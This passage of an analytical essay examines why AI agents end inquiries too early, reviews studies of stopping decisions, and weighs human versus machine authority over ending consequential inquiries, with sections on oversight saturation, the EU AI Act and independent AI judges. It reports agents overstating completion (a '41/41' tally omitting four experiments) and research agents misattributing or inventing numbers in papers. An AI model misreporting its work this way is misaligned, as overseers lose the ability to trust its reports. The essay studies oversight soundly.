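Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent managed its budget in the opposite way from the earlier one, using up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas. It had little left for a large test of the best idea, so it also ended up with too little evidence.

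Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The team discloses that some of its members had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself without human help. But their agents completed all of the engineering, which most of the colleagues they surveyed beforehand had not expected, so the study wasn't set up just to make agents look bad.

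### Agents that stop at better times

Other studies suggest that machines can learn to recognise when they have enough information. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to decide when a simulated doctor had asked a simulated patient enough questions. They defined "enough" by how well a separate model could diagnose the patient from the conversation so far.

The researchers first found conversations in which the last question and answer sharply raised the chance of a correct diagnosis. Then they copied each conversation and replaced that exchange with one that kept the chance below 30%. The model learned to stop in the original and continue in the copy. Because the two conversations differed only in the last exchange, the model couldn't learn to tell them apart by length or tone.

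After training on pairs, the model's tendency to stop rose sharply when the decisive information arrived. A model trained on the same number of ordinary examples became more likely to stop as the conversation went on, whatever the patient had said. Language models make a similar mistake when they end a text based on its length instead of its content. In a test on 102 conversations, half of them with enough information, the untrained model was right 57% of the time, and a model trained on pairs was right 85% of the time.

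The full method also trained the model to explain its decision before making it. That version was right only 66% of the time in the same test, although Liu and colleagues found some signs that what it had learned would transfer better to new cases. On skin diseases, which weren't part of its training, it still beat the strategy of always asking a fixed number of questions, but by a smaller margin. The untrained model and the one trained on ordinary examples did worse than that strategy.

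An approach that takes fewer resources is to have an agent write down what it needs to know before it starts searching. Choubey, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Don't Stop Early*, using a system that prepares reports on potential customers for sales staff. Before researching how a company is organised, for instance, an agent might note that it needs to identify the relevant teams, the key people, and who reports to whom. It then searches until it has found all of this.

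When Choubey and colleagues removed the conditions, the system stopped earlier. Its average number of public searches fell from 327 to 224, and the share of 124 checklist questions that it answered in useful detail fell from 82% to 74%. Part of the conditions' benefit may come simply from the extra searches. Testing this would require comparing the system with a version that runs 327 searches without any conditions. The agent also writes its own conditions, so it can still leave out something important.

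In 2025 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested AI systems on 304 difficult diagnostic cases from a medical journal. A system began with a short description of the patient and could ask questions or order tests, each at a price, until it committed to a diagnosis. In their best system, one language model played a panel of five doctors, including one who had to argue against the leading diagnosis and another who had to watch the costs. This system was right in about 80% of the cases and spent about 70% less on tests than the same model working alone, which was about as accurate.

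Experienced doctors were right in only about 20% of the cases, but they couldn't consult books, search engines or colleagues, which they would normally use. Every patient also had an unusual condition. A system could do well on these cases and still order far too many tests for a healthy person with a headache, because it never had to decide that nothing was wrong.

In each of these studies, people built some notion of what counts as enough evidence into the system, by labelling pairs of conversations, requiring written conditions, or putting a price on tests. The successes are still real, since doctors also learn when to stop from teachers, checklists and budgets. But they show what machines can do with such help, which was absent in most of the failures.

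### Why sufficiency might be hard for machines

One possible explanation is that models learn from finished works. The internet contains millions of reports, nearly all of them finished, but few record what the writer left unexamined and what she would have found there. A model could therefore learn what the end of a report looks like without learning how often reports end too soon.

Liu and colleagues tested part of this explanation. They kept the amount of training data the same and found that adding contrasting cases made a small model better at stopping. This shows that such cases help, but not that other models stop badly because they lack them. To test the explanation properly, someone would have to train large models with and without many such cases and compare them.

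A second explanation is that the people who rate models' answers usually see the answer and not the search behind it, so they may reward an answer for being clear, confident and well organised, as the inspector's report on 12 joints was. None of these studies varied what raters could see, so this explanation is still untested. The results from Shao and colleagues fit it loosely, because training that rewards correct answers made agents less likely to answer without good evidence. But when Zhang and colleagues broke the search tool of one of those agents, Search-R1, it was no more likely to stop after a longer run of failures, so rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to be enough to teach an agent when to stop.

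Missing evidence isn't in a model's input, which might explain why sufficiency is harder to judge than completeness. But it doesn't explain why machines would find sufficiency harder to judge than people do, because a human inspector who hasn't looked at the thirteenth joint lacks the same evidence. Nor does it explain some of the clearest failures. Claude Fable 5 had written down the four experiments it later missed, and the small models had a running count of useless results in their input.

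Where it does apply, the obvious remedy is to describe the missing evidence in the input. Choubey and colleagues did this with their written conditions, and it seemed to help, though they didn't separate its effect from the effect of searching more.

Agents may also stop too soon because they check their own work leniently. Lee and colleagues saw this in 58 of the 64 runs they examined, so there is little doubt that it happens. But they didn't compare these agents with otherwise identical ones that had a stricter checker, so nobody knows how much better the papers would have been. In the two case studies, the AI reviewer kept rejecting the drafts and the agents kept making small changes, which suggests that strict checking isn't enough.

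The explanation with the best experimental support is that agents don't turn their judgments into decisions. Zhang and colleagues tested it by changing one thing at a time, and got the same result when they repeated the main comparisons on 300 new questions. This failure may be mostly a weakness of small models, since Claude Sonnet 5 did better than the rest and they didn't test larger ones such as GPT-6 Astra. But where this explanation holds, the original hypothesis misdescribes the failure, because these agents could tell almost perfectly that their search results were useless. Someone who had recorded only when the agents stopped would have concluded that they couldn't tell.

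## Who should decide that an inquiry is over

Agents with a broken search tool did better when the harness made them stop after five useless results. People had chosen that limit, and a bad choice could at worst have led an agent to get a factual question wrong. If an agent inspects bridges, a badly chosen stopping point could kill someone, so it matters who has decision authority. Decision authority is the recognised right to make a decision, together with the duty to answer for it.

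### An argument for human authority

Call an inquiry consequential if a mistaken answer could seriously harm someone. One argument that people should decide when such an inquiry ends goes as follows:

1. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad each possible mistake would be.
2. So whoever ends a consequential inquiry has to weigh possible harms, usually to other people.
3. Only someone who can answer for a mistake should weigh harms to other people.
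4. No AI system can now answer for a mistake.
5. So people, and not AI systems, should decide when a consequential inquiry ends.

The first premise is Rudner's point about inductive risk. The more the bridge's owner stood to lose, the more confident he had to be before opening it.

The third premise doesn't restrict a painter much, since hardly anyone gets hurt if she stops too early. It is plausible for bridges because someone who must answer for a collapse has a reason to be careful, and victims can demand an explanation and compensation from that person. The premise rules out some decision-makers, but those who are answerable may still judge badly. For example, an owner who would be liable for a collapse may care more about his repair bill than the drivers do.

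As for the fourth premise, an engineer who wrongly stops after 12 joints can lose her licence and have to pay damages and explain herself in court. An AI system has no licence or money to lose. Its developer can retrain it or switch it off, which may prevent further mistakes but doesn't compensate anyone already harmed.

However, a company can answer for its AI agents, much as the bridge's owner answers for his load-testing equipment. If the company pays for every mistake, someone is answerable for each decision to stop, even though no person made it. A defender of the argument could reply that paying afterwards isn't the same as weighing the harm beforehand, and that perhaps nobody at the company ever thought about this bridge. That seems right, but it only shows that some answerable person has to weigh the harms at some point, not that she has to do it when the inquiry ends.

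### Weighing the harms in advance

She could do it before the inquiry starts, by setting a threshold and letting a machine apply it. Someone who makes this objection accepts the first four premises but denies that the conclusion follows, because a machine that only checks whether the total has passed the threshold doesn't weigh any evidence.

In many large clinical trials, a data monitoring committee of outside experts reviews the results as they come in. The US Food and Drug Administration describes these committees in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). The agency published a draft replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, in 2024 but had not finalized it by July 2026.

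The sponsor or the trial's leaders usually propose a stopping boundary, and the committee reviews it before it is final. If the results cross the boundary, the committee will usually recommend stopping, but it doesn't have to. FDA expects the committee to use its own judgment when, for example, a drug clearly works but new safety problems make it uncertain whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The committee can also usually require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

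Even a boundary that takes safety into account could still miss risks because, as the FDA points out, nobody can list every risk before a trial starts. A threshold covers only the mistakes its author anticipated, so the objection is strongest for routine inquiries, where surprises are rare or do little harm.

The sponsor decides after the committee makes a recommendation, normally without having seen the results the committee has. This is deliberate, because if the sponsor knew which treatment was ahead and then changed the trial's design, nobody could be sure that the early results hadn't influenced the change. In 1967, advisers to the US National Institutes of Health recommended such committees partly because people who run a trial may not be objective about its early results. The committees aren't fully independent either, since the sponsor generally chooses and pays the members.

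A sponsor could replace the committee with an AI system and keep the final decision, which would satisfy the argument's conclusion. But FDA advises committees to support some recommendations with only the minimum data that the sponsor needs for a reasoned decision. A sponsor who received only that much data from the AI system would have full authority but would depend on the system for nearly everything she knew about the evidence.

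### Signing for a search

Lawyers in American lawsuits divide the work differently. Each side may have to search its own files for documents the other side has requested, and there may be too many files to read. In one common method, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses the labels to rank the rest. The lawyers then read from the top of the list until they decide to stop.

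Suppose a company has 100,000 documents. Its lawyers read the top 20,000 and find 9,000 relevant ones. They then draw 1,500 at random from the 80,000 they haven't read, and find that 15 of these, or 1%, are relevant. This suggests that about 800 relevant documents remain, so the lawyers have found about 92% of the total:

9,000 / (9,000 + 800) ≈ 0.92

Because the sample is small, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 87% to 95%.

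The software can do this calculation, but under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer has to sign the response to the other side's request. Her signature certifies that she made a reasonable inquiry. If she had no good justification for certifying this, the judge must penalise her, her client or both. She doesn't have to find everything. Judge Andrew Peck wrote in 2012, in an early decision approving the use of such software, that the rules don't require perfection.

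Whether 92% is reasonable depends on things the sample can't show. The missing 800 documents may duplicate ones the lawyers have already found, or one may be the letter in which the bridge's owner admits he ignored a warning. The lawyer has to consider what the case is about, how much money is at stake, and what more reading would cost.

The lawyer is also a strange person to trust with this decision, because her client may be better off if the letter stays in the pile. Since she is openly partisan, the arrangement relies on an opponent who wants the letter and can ask the judge to order a further search. A monitoring committee, by contrast, is supposed to be impartial. A company whose AI agent ends an internal inquiry may have neither an impartial decision-maker nor an opponent who can challenge the decision.

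### Whether people notice thin evidence

Giving people the authority to end an inquiry does little good if they use it badly, and people often stop at the wrong time. Doctors settle on a diagnosis too early, and experimenters stop checking when a result looks right. If a machine stopped at better times than a doctor, patients would have a good reason to prefer the machine's decision. A defender of human authority could reply that the doctor is free to follow the machine's advice, but this helps only if she can tell when the advice is bad.

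In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short programs with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's program had a fault that the automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions, so each participant had to decide whether passing them was enough evidence that the program worked.

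Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases and handed in a faulty program in the other 43. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. After seeing how their first-round programs had done, they fixed more faults (18 of 35, up from 10 of 36), but they were about as confident as before, whether or not they fixed the fault.

The seven advanced programmers caught 57% of the faults and the six beginners 17%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who didn't. A visible failure seems to have made people more careful only briefly. When the hidden fault came in the next task, they caught it in 12 of 24 cases, but when a task with a correct program came between, they caught it in 1 of 11. These numbers are small. The tasks also differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

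People spent nearly twice as long on the tasks in which they caught the fault, perhaps partly because they then had something to fix. They also had a little insight into how carefully they had checked, since those who caught one fault and missed another usually said they had checked more thoroughly in the task where they caught it. An employer might therefore learn more by asking an approver how thoroughly she checked than by asking how sure she is.

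A better view of what the agent had done might not have helped the participants much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. They could watch, question and correct the agent, but 10 of 12 attempts still ended in a wrong answer. For the last study, the researchers designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a reader of the report on 12 joints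 could think the same of the inspector's process.

These were small experiments on work that didn't matter to the participants. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most controlled studies of oversight for using artificial checking tasks. A programmer who will have to maintain the code may check it more carefully than the participants did, but she may check it less carefully if she has fifty programs to approve in a morning, which none of them had.

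### When approval becomes a habit

An engineer who has to approve 400 inspection reports in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is enough time to sign it but not to judge whether the inspector looked at enough joints. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents work faster than people can review, and describes how repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. Reviewers can go on like this for a long time before anything visibly fails.

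The engineer could review just some of the reports if the system helped her choose which ones. How much human review a system needs isn't obvious from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the cases with one system and 29.6% with the other.

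Nominal approval can be worse than none. Suppose 10 of every 100 reports rest on too little evidence and the engineer catches four of them, about the same proportion as the programmers caught of their faults. The other six now carry her signature, which may make others less likely to check them again. She will also be blamed if a bridge fails, though she never had the time to prevent it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act tries to address part of this problem by requiring human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, "remain aware" that people tend to rely too much on machines, override or reverse the system's output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. When certain systems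 identify someone by face or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, a few days before the duties for many high-risk systems were due to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

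Article 14 gives a person the power to interrupt a running system but doesn't require her to approve every output. That power doesn't help when an agent has stopped too early. She then has to reject its answer and start the inquiry again. Knowing about over-reliance may not help much either, judging by the programmers, who knew that the checks were incomplete.

How regulators will test whether oversight works also matters. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that the engineer exists, has had training and has a stop button, without revealing that she approves everything. A cheaper experiment, described in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them.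 If an employer slips ten reports with too few joints into the engineer's pile and she signs all ten, he learns that her approval means little.

### A judge outside the run

It may matter more that the reviewer didn't produce the result than that she is human. After all, the advisers who recommended monitoring committees in 1967 were worried about human investigators. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) tried giving the reviewer's job to a second model in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*.

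An agent tried to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires by raising a global score, which can hide local damage. For example, if ten regions count equally, the average stays the same when nine improve by 0.01 each and the tenth falls by 0.09. In one run, the agent produced two candidates that scored 0.6774 and 0.6767, a difference too small to mean anything. But the higher-scoring candidate lowered the score for northern forests by 0.086, while the other lowered it by only 0.004.

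The agent worked inside a control loop, a separate program that watched the run and sent summaries of the evidence to a second model acting as judge. The judge rejected the higher-scoring candidate because of the damage to the forests, and the other was accepted. The loop could also reopen a run after the agent had declared it finished. In one case it made the agent try combinations it had skipped, and the agent still kept the original model. In another it prevented the agent from stopping at a candidate that was no better than the original, given the noise in the score. When the researchers instead added a paragraph to the agent's instructions asking it to draw on ideas from other fields, the agent still stopped after one shallow pass.

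This is a good demonstration that software outside a run can reopen it, but weak evidence of how often reopening improves the result, because the clearest case is a single run, as Srinivasan and Paragiri acknowledge. The judge was also the same model as the agent, GPT-5.5. Although it hadn't produced the candidates, it may have been prone to miss the same faults. If an agent and an independent judge each miss a fault 20% of the time, both will miss it only 4% of the time, but if the judge misses whatever the agent misses, both will miss it 20% of the time.

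*Harness-Search* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar separation into a search system. When the searching agent proposes to stop, an auditor tries to write an answer from the evidence collected so far. If it can't, it lists what is missing, and the agent has to search in a new direction. On each of four tests, the system found more of the relevant documents than the best comparable system, by about 5 to 28 percentage points. But it also had a component to manage its memory, so this comparison doesn't show how much the auditor contributed.

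An independent judge also needs access to the evidence. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) warns that AI reviewers who see only an agent's paper can't detect misreported experiments, even ones the agent invented. Human and machine reviewers also seem to miss different things. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that agents reviewing 72 student research projects reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. It also cites a study in which an agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and a third check of the disagreements found mistakes on both sides.

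The objection is right that independence helps and that the reviewer needn't always be human. But it doesn't refute the argument about accountability, because a second model can't be held accountable for a mistake any more than the first can. Still, there is less reason to object to a machine that can only send an inquiry back for more work than to one that can close it. Wrongly reopening a bridge inspection usually wastes a few hours, while wrongly closing one can kill people. This doesn't hold everywhere, since patients in a trial may suffer if it continues unnecessarily.

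### Three ways to divide the work

In the first arrangement, a person sets the threshold and the machine stops when it reaches it. This takes little human time, even for thousands of inspections. The record has to contain the threshold and the original plan, saved where the machine can't change them, and progress has to be counted against that plan. Claude Fable 5's "41/41" referred to a list that already left out four experiments. The machine should also record what its threshold doesn't cover. If it is counting cracks and photographs a pier with no ground under it, it should report the pier to someone.

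In the second, a person approves each stop. She needs a detailed record, but also one she can read in the time she has. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a full list of an agent's steps overwhelmed people, while a summary could hide the step that went wrong. They suggest that the record should also cover what the agent looked for and didn't find, and which sources it never opened. The record also needs to be clearly written. One researcher who reviewed an agent's paper for Kirgis and colleagues found it so dense and full of hedges that it often obscured what the agent had done.

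The approver also has to be able to trace each number to its source. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run. An approver who only searched the agent's files for each number would find nearly all of them and approve. The record has to link each number to the run it describes. But a missing link doesn't prove that a claim is false, because most of the claims the study's automatic checker couldn't confirm turned out to be traceable.

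A person can approve fewer stops if she chooses them well. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a project in which an astronomer and an agent estimated the distances of galaxies. The agent worked alone within each of 16 rounds. Between rounds, the astronomer examined the evidence, sometimes with help from other agents that could question the analysis, and chose what to try next. The astronomer also decided when to end the search. An economist using the same system had to step in more often because the agent kept drifting from describing the data to making causal claims.

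In the third arrangement, the machine closes cases by itself and a person can reopen them. This arrangement requires the fullest record, because someone else may have to continue the inquiry months later. The record should include the raw data, the failed searches, and the reasons for rejecting each alternative. The FDA similarly recommends that sponsors keep the data sets behind every interim analysis, since it may ask for them after the trial.

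Somebody also needs a reason to reopen a case. People who think a decision has harmed them can complain, but only if they know that there was an inquiry. Otherwise, a reviewer can recheck some closed cases at random. If 1% of 10,000 closed cases are wrong and she rechecks 300, her sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If she recognises only 40% of the mistakes she sees, her chance of finding one falls to about 70%. If she finds three, about 97 wrong cases remain closed. Random checks can therefore show that the machine stops too early, but they correct few of its mistakes.

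Reopening an inquiry works best when people can undo the harm done in the meantime. A bank that wrongly refused a loan can usually still grant it. The owner of a bridge can set the threshold for evidence and let a machine send weak inspections back for more work. But he should still have an engineer approve opening the bridge, and give her enough time to read the record. If the bridge collapses, she can reopen the inquiry, but it will then be about why the bridge fell instead of whether it was safe to open.
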